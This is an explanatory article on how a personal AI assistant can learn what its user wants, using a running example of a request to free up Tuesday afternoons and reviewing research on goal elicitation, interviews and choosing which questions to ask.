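# How a personal AI assistant can learn what its user wants

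## What a personal assistant has to learn about its user

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers requests and carries out tasks for one person, using information it holds about that person. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri all do this to some degree. Older digital assistants mostly waited for commands such as "set a timer for ten minutes", which contained nearly everything the program needed. An assistant that moves meetings, drafts messages or buys tickets has to fill in many details that the person left out. The right details depend on the person's goal, meaning the outcome they want, which may be quite different from the instruction they give.

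### One request, three possible goals

Suppose a user with an office job and a daughter at school types "free up my Tuesday afternoons". She may want the time for exercise, for her family or for more work. The right help depends on which she wants, and the request doesn't show that.

If the user wants to exercise, she needs perhaps ninety minutes. A meeting can move to later the same afternoon as long as one gap of that length is left, and a Wednesday morning might work just as well for the exercise. It would also help to book her a lane at the pool.

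Suppose a user asks her assistant to clear her afternoon. If she wants to see her daughter, she needs to be free from three o'clock, when school ends. Moving a four o'clock meeting to seven in the evening would clear the afternoon as she asked, but leave her worse off by taking up time she could spend with her daughter that evening.

If a user wants to get more work done, she needs a long unbroken block of time. The assistant should clear her meetings, her dentist appointment and her boiler appointment from that block, and it might sensibly silence her messages. Silencing them would be a bad mistake if she were a mother waiting to hear from her child's school.

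*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of the same difficulty. Someone reads about an unfamiliar city, works out in a spreadsheet whether they can afford to move there, and texts their partner about schools. They are plainly planning a move, but they could be doing it to build a stable home for a growing family or to leave a community where they no longer belong. The researchers argue that more data or a better model cannot always determine the reason. If so, an assistant that never asks will sometimes have to guess.

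### Instruction, intention, preference, goal, ideal state

In everyday speech, people use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of work on fitting AI systems to human values, found that researchers do too. The Tuesday request shows why it helps to distinguish these related terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the Tuesday case |
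|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The words the person gives | "Free up my Tuesday afternoons" |
| Intention | What the person means the assistant to do | Move the weekly meetings, leave the hospital appointment alone, start next week |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | She would rather lose the budget meeting than the team lunch |
| Goal | An outcome the person is trying to bring about | Regular time with her daughter |
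| Ideal state | How the person would like things to be, set against how they are now | Two afternoons a week with her daughter, where at present she has none |

The best known of these is the gap between what a user asks for and what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, because the traveller didn't think to rule out such a ticket.

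An assistant can carry out its user's intention perfectly and still miss her goal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people form intentions on bad information. Our user may want Tuesdays free because she believes her daughter's swimming club meets then, when the club has moved to Thursday. Gabriel also borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that intentions belong to partial plans, whose details people fill in later. On that account, the user may not yet have any view for the assistant to discover about what should happen when a client insists on Tuesday at four.

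*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that people often treat a goal as a strategy for pursuing some value, and that their preferences depend on how they currently understand their options. A user who wants her afternoons free to see her daughter may want that time in order to be a certain kind of parent. An assistant rarely needs to know that deeper value to move a meeting, but it does need to know at least the immediate reason for the instruction.

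Gabriel's own list also includes what a person would want if rational and informed, what is objectively good for them, and what is morally right. An assistant guided by either of the last two could override the user's wishes entirely, for instance for the sake of colleagues whose week she is about to rearrange.

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, by asking or observing them. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in an interview, a form or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want, given assumptions about their options, beliefs and mistakes.

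An assistant's inferences about its user depend heavily on those assumptions. Suppose the user declines a four o'clock meeting and leaves the office at three. Let *A* be the set of things she could have done, *a* the thing she did, and *u* a function that scores each option by how much she wants it. If she chose well by her own standards, then *u(a)* ≥ *u(b)* for every other option *b* in *A*. This condition can be satisfied by a function that ranks family time highest, one that ranks exercise or quiet work at home highest, or one that gives every option the same score. Many different sets of wants make the same behaviour the best available, a problem that Gabriel, citing the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, calls by their term, degeneracy. Anyone who drops the assumption that she chose well has to replace it with some other account of her mistakes.

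A user model is everything the assistant has recorded or inferred about its user and uses when it responds. Projection is the error of treating a goal the assistant has supplied or guessed as the user's own. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warns that Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infer that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son. Woodward suggests that the user tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That removes the wrong preference but doesn't tell Gemini why he goes.

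### From evidence to action and back

An assistant that acts on a person's goals works in a five-part loop: evidence about the user, a user model, a set of goals, an action and a correction.

In the Tuesday case, the evidence might include the request, a year of calendar entries and an email from the school. The assistant condenses these into a user model, with entries such as "has a daughter, aged nine" and "often works late on Tuesdays". It uses the model to list candidate goals, including family time. It then acts, perhaps by moving the four o'clock meeting to Wednesday. The user replies "no, I need Wednesday clear for the audit", which becomes new evidence.

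Sapkota and colleagues built a research system called Tempo that infers a person's strivings from screenshots of their computer use and a short self-description. "Strivings" is the psychologist Robert Emmons's word for long-term pursuits that a person keeps returning to across different activities. The person can rewrite, merge, move or delete what Tempo infers. Tempo treats those edits as constraints on every later round of inference, and its code blocks automatic changes to any entry the person has edited.

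Consumer products often go from evidence to a user model to an action without inferring the user's goal. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks ChatGPT what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. Leaving out the goal hardly matters for lunch, but it matters more when an assistant clears the user's Tuesday afternoon, because the calendar will look the same even if the assistant cleared it for the wrong reason.

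### What assistants store and read in late 2026

The large consumer assistants now use saved memories, standing instructions, past conversations and connected accounts. The combination varies by company, plan and country.

Saved memories are notes that the assistant keeps between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves some details because the user asks it to and others because they look useful, and the newer version of the feature also continually updates a broader summary of the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude files notes by topic during the conversation, so if a deadline changes in one chat, Claude can use the new date in the next. By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. This protection is reasonable, but it can leave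 notes incomplete. If our user wants her Tuesdays free for physiotherapy, Claude may save the request without the reason, unless she has switched sensitive topics on.

Standing instructions are guidance the user writes once and the assistant applies from then on. OpenAI calls them custom instructions and distinguishes them from memory, which builds up across conversations. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the product page for Gemini's personalisation feature, invites users to have Gemini remember their preferences about work, hobbies and "life goals".

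Past conversations are a third source. ChatGPT looks through them when it predicts that the context will improve a response, and Claude can search them on paid plans.

The widest range of evidence comes from connected accounts. ChatGPT can use files the user has stored with it and connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini can connect to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and Google's help pages also list Calendar and Drive. The Gemini feature is still in beta, and Google does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, could already read Gmail, Calendar and Photos. On 23 November Google began adding Wallet, which holds payment information, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow, according to ETV Bharat's *Google AI Mode Can Now Use Drive And Wallet* (2026). Apple advertises that its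 new Siri AI "understands your personal context", and MacRumors names Mail, Messages and Photos among the apps it can draw on. Apple is releasing it in English first, and will not initially offer it on iPhones, iPads or watches in the European Union.

An assistant with these permissions could therefore hold plenty of evidence about how its user spends their time, but it is less clear that any assistant explicitly records what that time is for. Google's new Memory summary shows Gemini users what it has stored about them. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) lists its categories as personal data and relationships, professional background and projects, travel and devices, media and entertainment, and fitness and lifestyle. Anthropic's examples of what Claude remembers are similar and include roles, projects, people, places and working style. A goal could fit under any of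 these headings, but none is specifically for goals.

Users can correct much of what assistants store. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that Gemini users can view, edit and delete entries, though officially the feature is only for adults in the United States on a paid plan. ChatGPT and Claude have comparable controls, but such controls do not cover everything. OpenAI states that its memory summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under a personalised answer may not show every factor behind it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the original. With Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. Kumari, in *AI memory explained*, quotes the software executive Sriram Subramanya on deeper layers that users often cannot see, such as the numerical encodings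 some systems use to personalise answers. A user may therefore correct the visible entry and still get answers that reflect the old one.

### Three tests of success

Companies tend to report how well an assistant's memory works. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's factual recall was 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier, and its "preference adherence" was 71.3%, up from 55.3%. Good recall is useful, but an assistant can remember the Tuesday request word for word without knowing what the user wants the afternoons for. Three other tests come closer to measuring that understanding: whether the user model predicts the user's next choice, whether the user recognises the model as accurate, and whether the user is later glad of what the assistant did with it.

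Prediction is the easiest to score. Researchers withhold some of a person's choices from the system and count how many of these held-out choices it predicts correctly. Ellis and Huang did this with 267 people who chose between two lotteries at a time. For each person, they gave one AI agent the person's 13 earlier choices and another agent instructions the person had written. On 13 new pairs of lotteries, the agent with the choices matched the person 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

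To test whether people recognize themselves in an assistant's model of them, researchers have to show them the model and ask. Sapkota and colleagues ran Tempo for a week on the computers of 14 people, who then rated the strivings it had inferred on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants gave 80% of the strivings a score of at least 1 for accuracy, meaning that the description fitted what they had done. The researchers asked separately about alignment, meaning whether a striving reflected the person's priorities. This distinction matters because people don't always care about the things they do. Even the full system made some confident mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

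Whether users are later glad of what the assistant did is the hardest thing to measure, and neither study tried. Ellis and Huang compared the agents' picks with choices that people made in the same session, and Tempo's participants rated descriptions of themselves but never experienced any action based on them. Yet this test comes closest to what people want an assistant for. A model can be very good at predicting the preferences people reveal through choices and clicks and still serve them badly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that these preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or "adaptive", meaning trimmed to fit the person's circumstances.

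The Tuesday request shows how an entry can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the calendar shows that the user has accepted every late meeting for a year. A model with the entry "puts work first on Tuesdays" will correctly predict that she accepts the next one. But she rejects that entry when she sees it, because she says yes to the meetings out of difficulty refusing her manager. If the entry is changed to "wants Tuesday afternoons with her daughter", she agrees with it at once, but the model then wrongly predicts that she will decline the next late meeting.

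A model can also pass both tests and still lead to regret. Suppose the user says she wants to exercise, and the model records this and correctly predicts that she will swim every Tuesday afternoon. Two years later, her daughter has moved away to live with the girl's father, and the user wishes she had spent those afternoons differently.

The reverse can happen too. The assistant wrongly concludes that she wants to swim and blocks out the hours from two to five. She uses the time to collect her daughter from school and is delighted with the arrangement. Her delight is weak evidence that the user model is accurate, because the assistant got her goal wrong and left the right hours free by chance. Someone would still have to ask her what she did with the time to learn whether the model was any good.

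## Interviewing a person about their goals

The most direct way for an assistant to find out why its user wants her Tuesday afternoons free is to ask her. It could start by asking for a list of her goals, but the list alone would be a poor guide because people tend to leave out about half of what matters to them, sometimes including what matters most.

### What people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well business students could list what they wanted from decisions they knew well. In the paper, an "objective" is anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision, whether a large goal or a small want, such as a school in a convenient place.

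In the first experiment, students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and listed every objective that seemed relevant. They next read a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. Then each student matched the objectives they had ticked with the ones they had written. If a student ticked "availability of electives" but had written nothing like it, the researchers counted that objective as missed. The researchers ran the experiment twice more with other students, changing some details. The figures below are averages per student.

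| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (weekend executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missed objectives were important. On average, the full-time students had missed four of the ten objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they put first. These students did the ranking straight after the matching, so they may have favoured objectives they remembered writing. The executive students ranked theirs a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written, and 35% had missed the objective they put first.

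Students missed more than half of their objectives even with extra time to think. Bond and colleagues gave them a week while they were applying for internships, sent a reminder partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. The students later rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had written down averaged 7.4, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8.

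Some of the missed objectives may be wants that the master list created or strengthened. To check that the internship students weren't rating everything highly, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", and its average rating was only 2.9. But this check is weaker than it looks, because the students had already ticked the missed objectives as important and had never ticked the mentoring one.

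Other errors probably made the students' own lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". The researchers did not test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions, though they expect that they do.

A skilled interviewer may not get the whole list either. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about what a new company, Seagate Software, should achieve. He let them talk, then asked about areas they had barely touched, such as customers, and afterwards sent each a written list to correct. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. They agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but this is weaker evidence than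 the students' ticks because no executive marked which of the 39 objectives they had personally overlooked.

### Getting people to add more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had students list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them what they had missed and asked why they had missed it. About half of the 78 who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

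The earlier experiments offer some support for the first explanation. The researchers sorted the business school objectives into four categories. Students had written an average of 2.60 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst-covered one. The researchers calculated that these figures would be 1.84 and 1.36 if category made no difference. Part of that gap is an artefact, because picking each person's best and worst categories exaggerates the difference even if people think of objectives at random.

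The researchers then tested different ways of prompting people for more objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and each received one of six requests to extend the list. The simplest request was to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a statement that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that most can think of more.

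| Request | Students who added at least one | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 20% | 0.55 |
| Explanation, then "add any" | 88% | 2.77 |
| Explanation, then "add any", with four categories to consider | 81% | 3.56 |
| Explanation, then "add at least three" | 87% | 3.08 |
| Explanation, then "add at least six" | 94% | 3.90 |
| Explanation, then "add at least nine" | 87% | 4.87 |

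Many conversations end with "Is there anything else?", a question that is close to useless on these figures. The explanation made the biggest difference, presumably because it gave students a reason to believe there was more to find. Asking for a high number helped further. Across all the requests, students rated the additions about as important as the originals (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9), which suggests they did not generally pad the list with trivial objectives, even though some had to find nine more. The categories added little once students had read the explanation, and that small gain could be chance.

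Giving people examples seems to make them miss more of their own objectives. In another experiment, Bond and colleagues first gave some students four sample objectives, such as "school reputation". Those students later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, against 7.9 for students given no samples. The samples probably fixed their attention on similar objectives. Memory researchers have found a comparable effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

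An assistant that opens with "Would you like more time for exercise, for instance?" may make it harder for the user to think of her own goals, such as attending her daughter's swimming gala. It may also give her a goal she didn't have. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first, try to double its length, and only then look at a ready-made one.

### An interview about Tuesday afternoons

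An interviewer can also ask about the user's life and her reasons, which a list leaves out. For example, an assistant might interview the user about her request before changing her calendar.

The assistant begins with the user's present circumstances, asking, "What does a Tuesday afternoon look like at the moment?" She says she has a budget meeting at two and a client call at four, and a neighbour collects her daughter from school. The assistant could have found the meetings in her calendar, but it could not have known about the neighbour.

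Next the assistant asks about a recent, concrete episode: "What happened last Tuesday, from lunch onwards?" The user says a client call ran over and she got home at seven. By then her daughter, who had fallen out with a friend that day, had already told the neighbour all about it and didn't want to go through it again. If the assistant had asked only about typical Tuesdays, the user might have repeated her timetable.

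The assistant now has a guess about what is wrong, but it shouldn't act on it yet. It asks why she wants the afternoon free, and she says she wants to collect her daughter. It asks what collecting her would give them that the evening doesn't, and she says that her daughter talks on the walk home and goes quiet once they are indoors. When it asks why that matters to her, she says, "I want to know what's going on in her life." When it asks why again, she can only say that this is her daughter.

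In laddering, the interviewer asks why something matters, then why that answer matters, and stops when the person reaches something they want for its own sake. Bond and colleagues call that final answer a fundamental objective and the earlier ones means objectives. The same goal can be either, depending on the person. Knowledge, for example, is a means objective for someone who studies only to earn more, but a fundamental objective for someone who simply enjoys knowing things. An assistant therefore can't infer why a user wants something from why most people want it.

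The ladder changes the plan here. The user needs to be at the school gate at three and free for the walk home, which takes much less than an afternoon. The assistant could move the budget meeting to the morning and leave the client call at four, as long as she can take it from home.

Laddering can go too far, because people don't always know their own reasons, and someone who has run out of real ones may invent one to be polite. The assistant can stop once another answer wouldn't change which meeting it moves.

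The assistant then looks for a contrast, a case where the preference doesn't hold: "When would you rather keep a Tuesday meeting?" She would keep it during the school holidays and the week of the annual audit. Without that question, the assistant might have turned down Tuesday meetings all through August to leave time for the school run, even though there is no school then.

The assistant then reads back what it has understood: "In term time, you want to collect your daughter from school on Tuesdays, because she talks to you on the walk home." The user replies that any school day would do, and that she said Tuesday only because it has the fewest meetings. That gives the assistant four other days to try if the budget meeting can't move. She might never have volunteered this, but the assistant's summary made it easy to point out.

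Finally, the assistant applies the lesson of the internship experiment and asks what is missing: "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them the first time. What else should your afternoons make room for?" After some thought, she says that she hopes for a promotion this year and doesn't want her manager to think she is losing interest. The assistant waits until then to bring up areas she hasn't mentioned, such as health, money and friends, and she says she wouldn't mind swimming again. It should record that it brought up health before she did, because a want that appears only after a prompt may be one she had forgotten or just a polite answer.

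The assistant has now learned that the user has two goals that may conflict. If it declines meetings without telling her manager, she can do the school run, but it could hurt her chances of promotion. It has also asked roughly ten questions, which is far too many for a single calendar change. A sensible assistant would keep the full interview for requests that will shape many later decisions, and otherwise ask only the one or two questions most likely to change the plan.

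### Fixed, semi-structured and open formats

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes the usual range of interview formats in software engineering, where analysts interview people to find out what a new program has to do.

In a structured interview, everyone answers the same predefined questions. The answers are easy to compare, but the interviewer can't follow up. On a fixed form, our user might give her top priority as "family", which is true but not enough for the assistant to know to keep three o'clock free. An unstructured interview uses open-ended questions. It can bring out things nobody expected, but it takes longer and gives less consistent results. The user might talk for ten minutes about the neighbour and never get to the promotion. A semi-structured interview combines guiding questions with freedom to pursue the answers. The Tuesday interview was semi-structured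 because the assistant knew which steps to cover but based its wording on what the user had just said.

Until recently, a semi-structured interview required a trained interviewer. A language model can now do it cheaply, though it may need careful instructions. Korn and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4o to interview people about software they wanted. At first it behaved like an assistant, waiting for the user's input instead of leading the conversation. After they told it to ask questions actively, it sometimes asked too many at once. They settled on a three-sentence instruction that limited it to one question at a time, or two if both were about the same topic. They also wrote a much longer version that took the chatbot through five steps and had it ask people to imagine using the finished program.

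An assistant that has worked for someone for months should build on what it already knows. Daniel Miessler's open-source assistant, PAI, keeps its user's goals in a file called TELOS and has an interview command for updating that file and several others. According to *Interview*, the command's documentation page, PAI reads the existing files, checks how long ago each section was updated, and starts with the sections most in need of a check. It goes through numbered entries, such as goals, one at a time, asking "still right?" about each. It stops if the user replies "enough" or "later".

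The design rules are sensible. PAI must not ask general questions such as "what's your mission?" when the answer is already on file, and it must not assume that a goal no longer applies because it is old. This would help our user in two years' time, when her daughter may prefer to walk home with friends and an assistant that never checked would still be keeping three o'clock free.

However, asking "still right?" can reveal a goal that has expired but is unlikely to reveal one the user never mentioned, because it only covers existing entries. It resembles the plain request to review a list, after which four out of five business students added nothing. If an assistant relied on this question alone, its record could be up-to-date but include only half of what its user wants. PAI's check-in would probably work better if it also told the user that the list is likely to be incomplete and asked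 for more goals.

### Asking for reasons without supplying them

An interviewer who asks why something matters can easily suggest the answer. For example, "Is that because you miss your daughter?" is hard to answer no to. *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) presents an interview designed to avoid this.

One language model interviews another to create realistic simulated users for testing programs that recommend films. The second model bases its answers on a real person's record of liked and disliked films and one of that person's past conversations. The interviewer has no access to the record, so it can't steer the conversation towards the answers it contains.

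Each interview has ten messages. In the first six, the interviewee talks fairly freely, starting from a question such as "Walk me through the last movie you really enjoyed". In the last four, the interviewer stops collecting new topics and asks about one or two specific things the interviewee mentioned. It may ask what exactly about this works for them, when the preference doesn't hold, or what they mean by a word they used. It must use the interviewee's own vocabulary, and it may not challenge them or introduce any film, director or genre they haven't mentioned.

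These rules would also work well for a personal assistant. If our user says she wants "breathing space", the assistant should ask what that would look like on an ordinary day instead of offering her a solution such as a yoga class.

The interviews made the simulated users more specific. One asked a film recommender for "relentless pacing" and tight choreography, while a version built without the interview asked for "some intense action". Shahabi and colleagues measured how varied a user's comments were with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the comments that concern aspect *i* of a film, such as its pacing or its acting. A user who talks about two aspects equally often scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The average was 1.62 with the interview, roughly what five equally common aspects would give, and 0.86 without it, which corresponds to two or three.

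Entropy measures how varied the comments are, not whether they are accurate. Another language model checked the simulated user's answers against the real person's record and raised 676 objections across 300 interviews. More than half were for what the researchers call caricature, and most of these concerned reasons the simulated user had invented for real preferences. In one case, the record showed that the person disliked *The Hangover* and *Superbad*. The simulated user explained that they were "loud and obnoxious", but nothing in the record supported that reason, and the person liked other comedies that were just as broad.

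The instructions may have encouraged this. Shahabi and colleagues told the interviewee it could answer "I'm not sure", but they also told it to name a specific scene, line or choice whenever the interviewer asked why it liked a film. They dropped 196 of its answers before building the final profiles. Three human judges examined a sample of the claims in those profiles and found that 94% were at least partly supported, but only 41% were fully supported. Claims about how the person makes decisions were the least well supported.

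The experiment also can't show how much the interview itself contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test having a language model guess the same traits from the record alone. And because a language model played the interviewee, none of the new detail came from the person being described.

Real people can invent reasons too, and an assistant can't reliably tell when they do. It could at least store a preference separately from the reason given for it, so that it can keep the preference if the user later rejects the reason.

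### How much an interview adds

There is some evidence that a language model can interview roughly as well as a person. Korn and colleagues tested their chatbot in 33 simulated interviews, where it made about as many mistakes as human interviewers and drew out up to 73.7% of the software requirements.

That percentage can't be carried over to personal goals, because calculating it requires a complete list of requirements, and no such list exists for what a person wants from her life. Korn and colleagues also still prefer human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases. They see the chatbot mainly as a way to interview large numbers of people in a first round, after which a human analyst can ask better questions. A personal assistant has only one person to interview and no analyst to hand over to, so it would have to handle the sensitive parts itself.

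A separate question is whether the answers help a system predict what the person will choose. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews to model people. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested whether an interview helps a system predict how much a person will like a photograph, which is a narrower task and easier to score.

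Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and then answered 35 typed questions about their tastes. Some questions were about more than pictures, such as the things and experiences they generally avoid. Two AI agents conducted the interviews together. The Analyzer summarised each answer, wrote hypotheses about the person's taste and listed points to explore. The Interviewer used those notes to choose its next question, while tracking how many questions it had left and which topics it still had to cover. In the Tuesday interview, an Analyzer might have noted "the neighbour knows more about the daughter's day than she does", and the Interviewer could then have asked about the walk home.

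The prediction system learned from 255 of each person's ratings and predicted the other 45. It started from the output of a neural network trained to judge images. A language model then used the ratings and the interview notes to propose further features that might matter to the person, and scored every photograph on each one. The system combined all of this into one prediction.

| System | Average error, in points on the 1–5 scale |
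|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.561 |
| Full system without the interview | 0.552 |
| Full system with the interview | 0.549 |

The full system's scores with and without the interview differed by 0.003 of a point, and Abe and colleagues report no test of that difference. They conclude that the interview plays a crucial role because the full system beat the neural network by a statistically significant margin only when it had the interview. That conclusion doesn't follow, because measuring what the interview added requires comparing the full system with and without it.

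The system did better on photographs that people had given the top rating, where its error was 21% lower on average than the neural network's. This is encouraging, since an assistant probably gains most from knowing what its user cares about strongly. But the comparison was again with the neural network alone, so the improvement may have come from the extra features rather than the interview.

The researchers also gave human volunteers the same task. Each studied another participant's 255 ratings and the interview notes, then predicted the remaining 45 ratings. The volunteers did worse than every AI system in the study. They tended to project their own taste, guessing too high when they liked a photograph more than the other person did. This suggests that replacing the AI interviewer with a thoughtful human would not remove the problem.

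The system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave more than two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. Random variation in the ratings could be a simpler explanation. Suppose each rating is the person's steady taste plus some random variation on the day. Two ratings of the same photograph then differ because both vary, while a system that had learned the steady taste would be off only by the variation in the original rating. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the gap between two ratings will be √2, or about 1.4, times as large on average as that system's error. The system could therefore come closer to the original rating than the person's second rating does, without having learned anything about their taste that they don't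 know themselves.

The study didn't compare the interview with a written questionnaire on the same ten topics, so it doesn't show whether a conversation works better. If a questionnaire worked as well, an assistant could save its user a lot of typing by using one.

The interview had little to add because the system already had 255 ratings from each person. An assistant in its first week with a new user has almost no choices to learn from, and it will never have many for some of the most important decisions. Someone deciding whether to move to another city, for example, may have moved only once before or never. Interviews should help more in such cases, and repeating the experiment with ten ratings per person would be a simple way to test this.

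## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

An assistant that can ask only one or two questions has to choose the most helpful ones and decide when to stop asking and act. One approach is to assign a probability to each goal the user might have, then look for questions whose answers would change those probabilities.

### How much an answer tells the assistant

Suppose the assistant reads "free up my Tuesday afternoons". From what it already knows, it estimates a 0.5 probability that the user wants to exercise, 0.3 that she wants family time, and 0.2 that she wants more work. These starting probabilities are its prior.

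Entropy, which appeared earlier as a measure of how varied someone's comments are, also measures how uncertain the assistant is. If *G* is the user's goal and *p*(*g*) is the probability of each candidate, then

*H*(*G*) = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 bits when the assistant is sure of the goal and 1 bit when the assistant has narrowed the goal to two equally likely options. Here it is 1.49 bits.

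The assistant considers asking, "Should the time stay free of appointments?" In this example, more work would mean seeing more clients, unlike the quiet desk work of the earlier example, so it would fill the hours with appointments again. She would say yes with probability 0.9 if she wants exercise or family time, and 0.1 if she wants more work. The probabilities aren't 1 or 0 because people misread questions or answer with some exception in mind.

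To update the prior, the assistant multiplies each probability by the chance of the answer it received, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For a yes, the three products are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02. They add up to 0.74, which is the overall chance of a yes, so the probability of exercise becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.74, or 0.61.

| | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
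| Family | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| More work | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.49 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer *y* weighted by how likely it is:

Gain(*q*) = *H*(*G*) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*G* | *y*)

For this question, the gain is 1.49 − (0.74 × 1.11 + 0.26 × 1.18), or about 0.36 bits.

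### What the answer is worth

To decide whether to bother the user with a question, the assistant has to compare what it would do with the answer and what it would do without it. Knowing how many bits of information the answer would provide isn't enough.

Suppose serving the right goal scores 1 and serving a wrong one scores 0. Without asking, the assistant's best guess is exercise, so its expected score is 0.50. If it asks and the user says yes, exercise is still the best guess, with a probability of 0.61. If she says no, the assistant switches to more work, which is right with probability 0.69. Asking therefore raises the expected score to 0.74 × 0.61 + 0.26 × 0.69, or 0.63. That is a gain of 0.13, so the question is worth asking only if the burden of answering it is less than 0.13 on the same scale. If serving the right goal would save her an hour, 0.13 is just under eight minutes, and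 a yes-or-no question takes a few seconds to answer.

In general, if *u*(*a*, *G*) is how good action *a* is for a user with goal *G*, the value of a question is

Value(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) max *E*[*u*(*a*, *G*) | *y*] − max *E*[*u*(*a*, *G*)]

where *E* stands for the expected value and each maximum is over the actions open to the assistant.

This question is decent, but a better one is available. Whatever the user answers, the assistant never acts on family time, so it fails her whenever she wants that. If it instead asked, "Is this for exercise, family or more clients?" and she answered reliably, its expected result would rise from 0.50 to 1.

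A question can also be very informative but useless. Suppose the assistant knows that the user wants to collect her daughter, but not whether they will then walk home or go to the grandmother's house. If both are equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information, almost three times as much as the question about appointments. But she has to be at the school gate at three either way, so the assistant would move the same meeting.

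The same question can lose its value as the assistant becomes more confident. Suppose the user has booked the pool several times, and the probabilities are now 0.8 for exercise, 0.15 for family and 0.05 for more work. Asking about appointments would still provide about 0.12 bits of information. But exercise would remain the best guess even after a no, so the answer wouldn't change the plan.

That is sensible if the 0.8 is right, but an overconfident assistant will judge most questions not worth asking. If it has misread the pool bookings, for example, the same calculation will lead it to skip the question that might have exposed the mistake.

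Looking only one question ahead can also make an assistant stop too early. In the pool example, a second question with the same answer probabilities would be worth nothing alone either. But if its errors were independent of the first question's, the best guess after two noes would be more work, and asking both questions would be worth about 0.03.

The value of asking also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a wrong guess counts as −1 instead of 0 because it would do harm, such as cancelling on an important client, the value of asking about appointments doubles to 0.26. If the user would notice the mistake and quickly undo it, a wrong guess might be worth 0.8, and the value of asking drops below 0.03. An assistant can therefore move an entry in the user's own calendar and tell her afterwards, but should usually ask before it emails a client.

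Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this kind of rule into language-model agents, which weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort it would demand of the user. A common alternative is to have an agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, but developers have to tune the threshold for each task, and it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agents that weighed benefit against effort consistently did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Their largest advantage, 1.36 points on a scale of benefit minus user effort, came where questions demanded a lot of effort.

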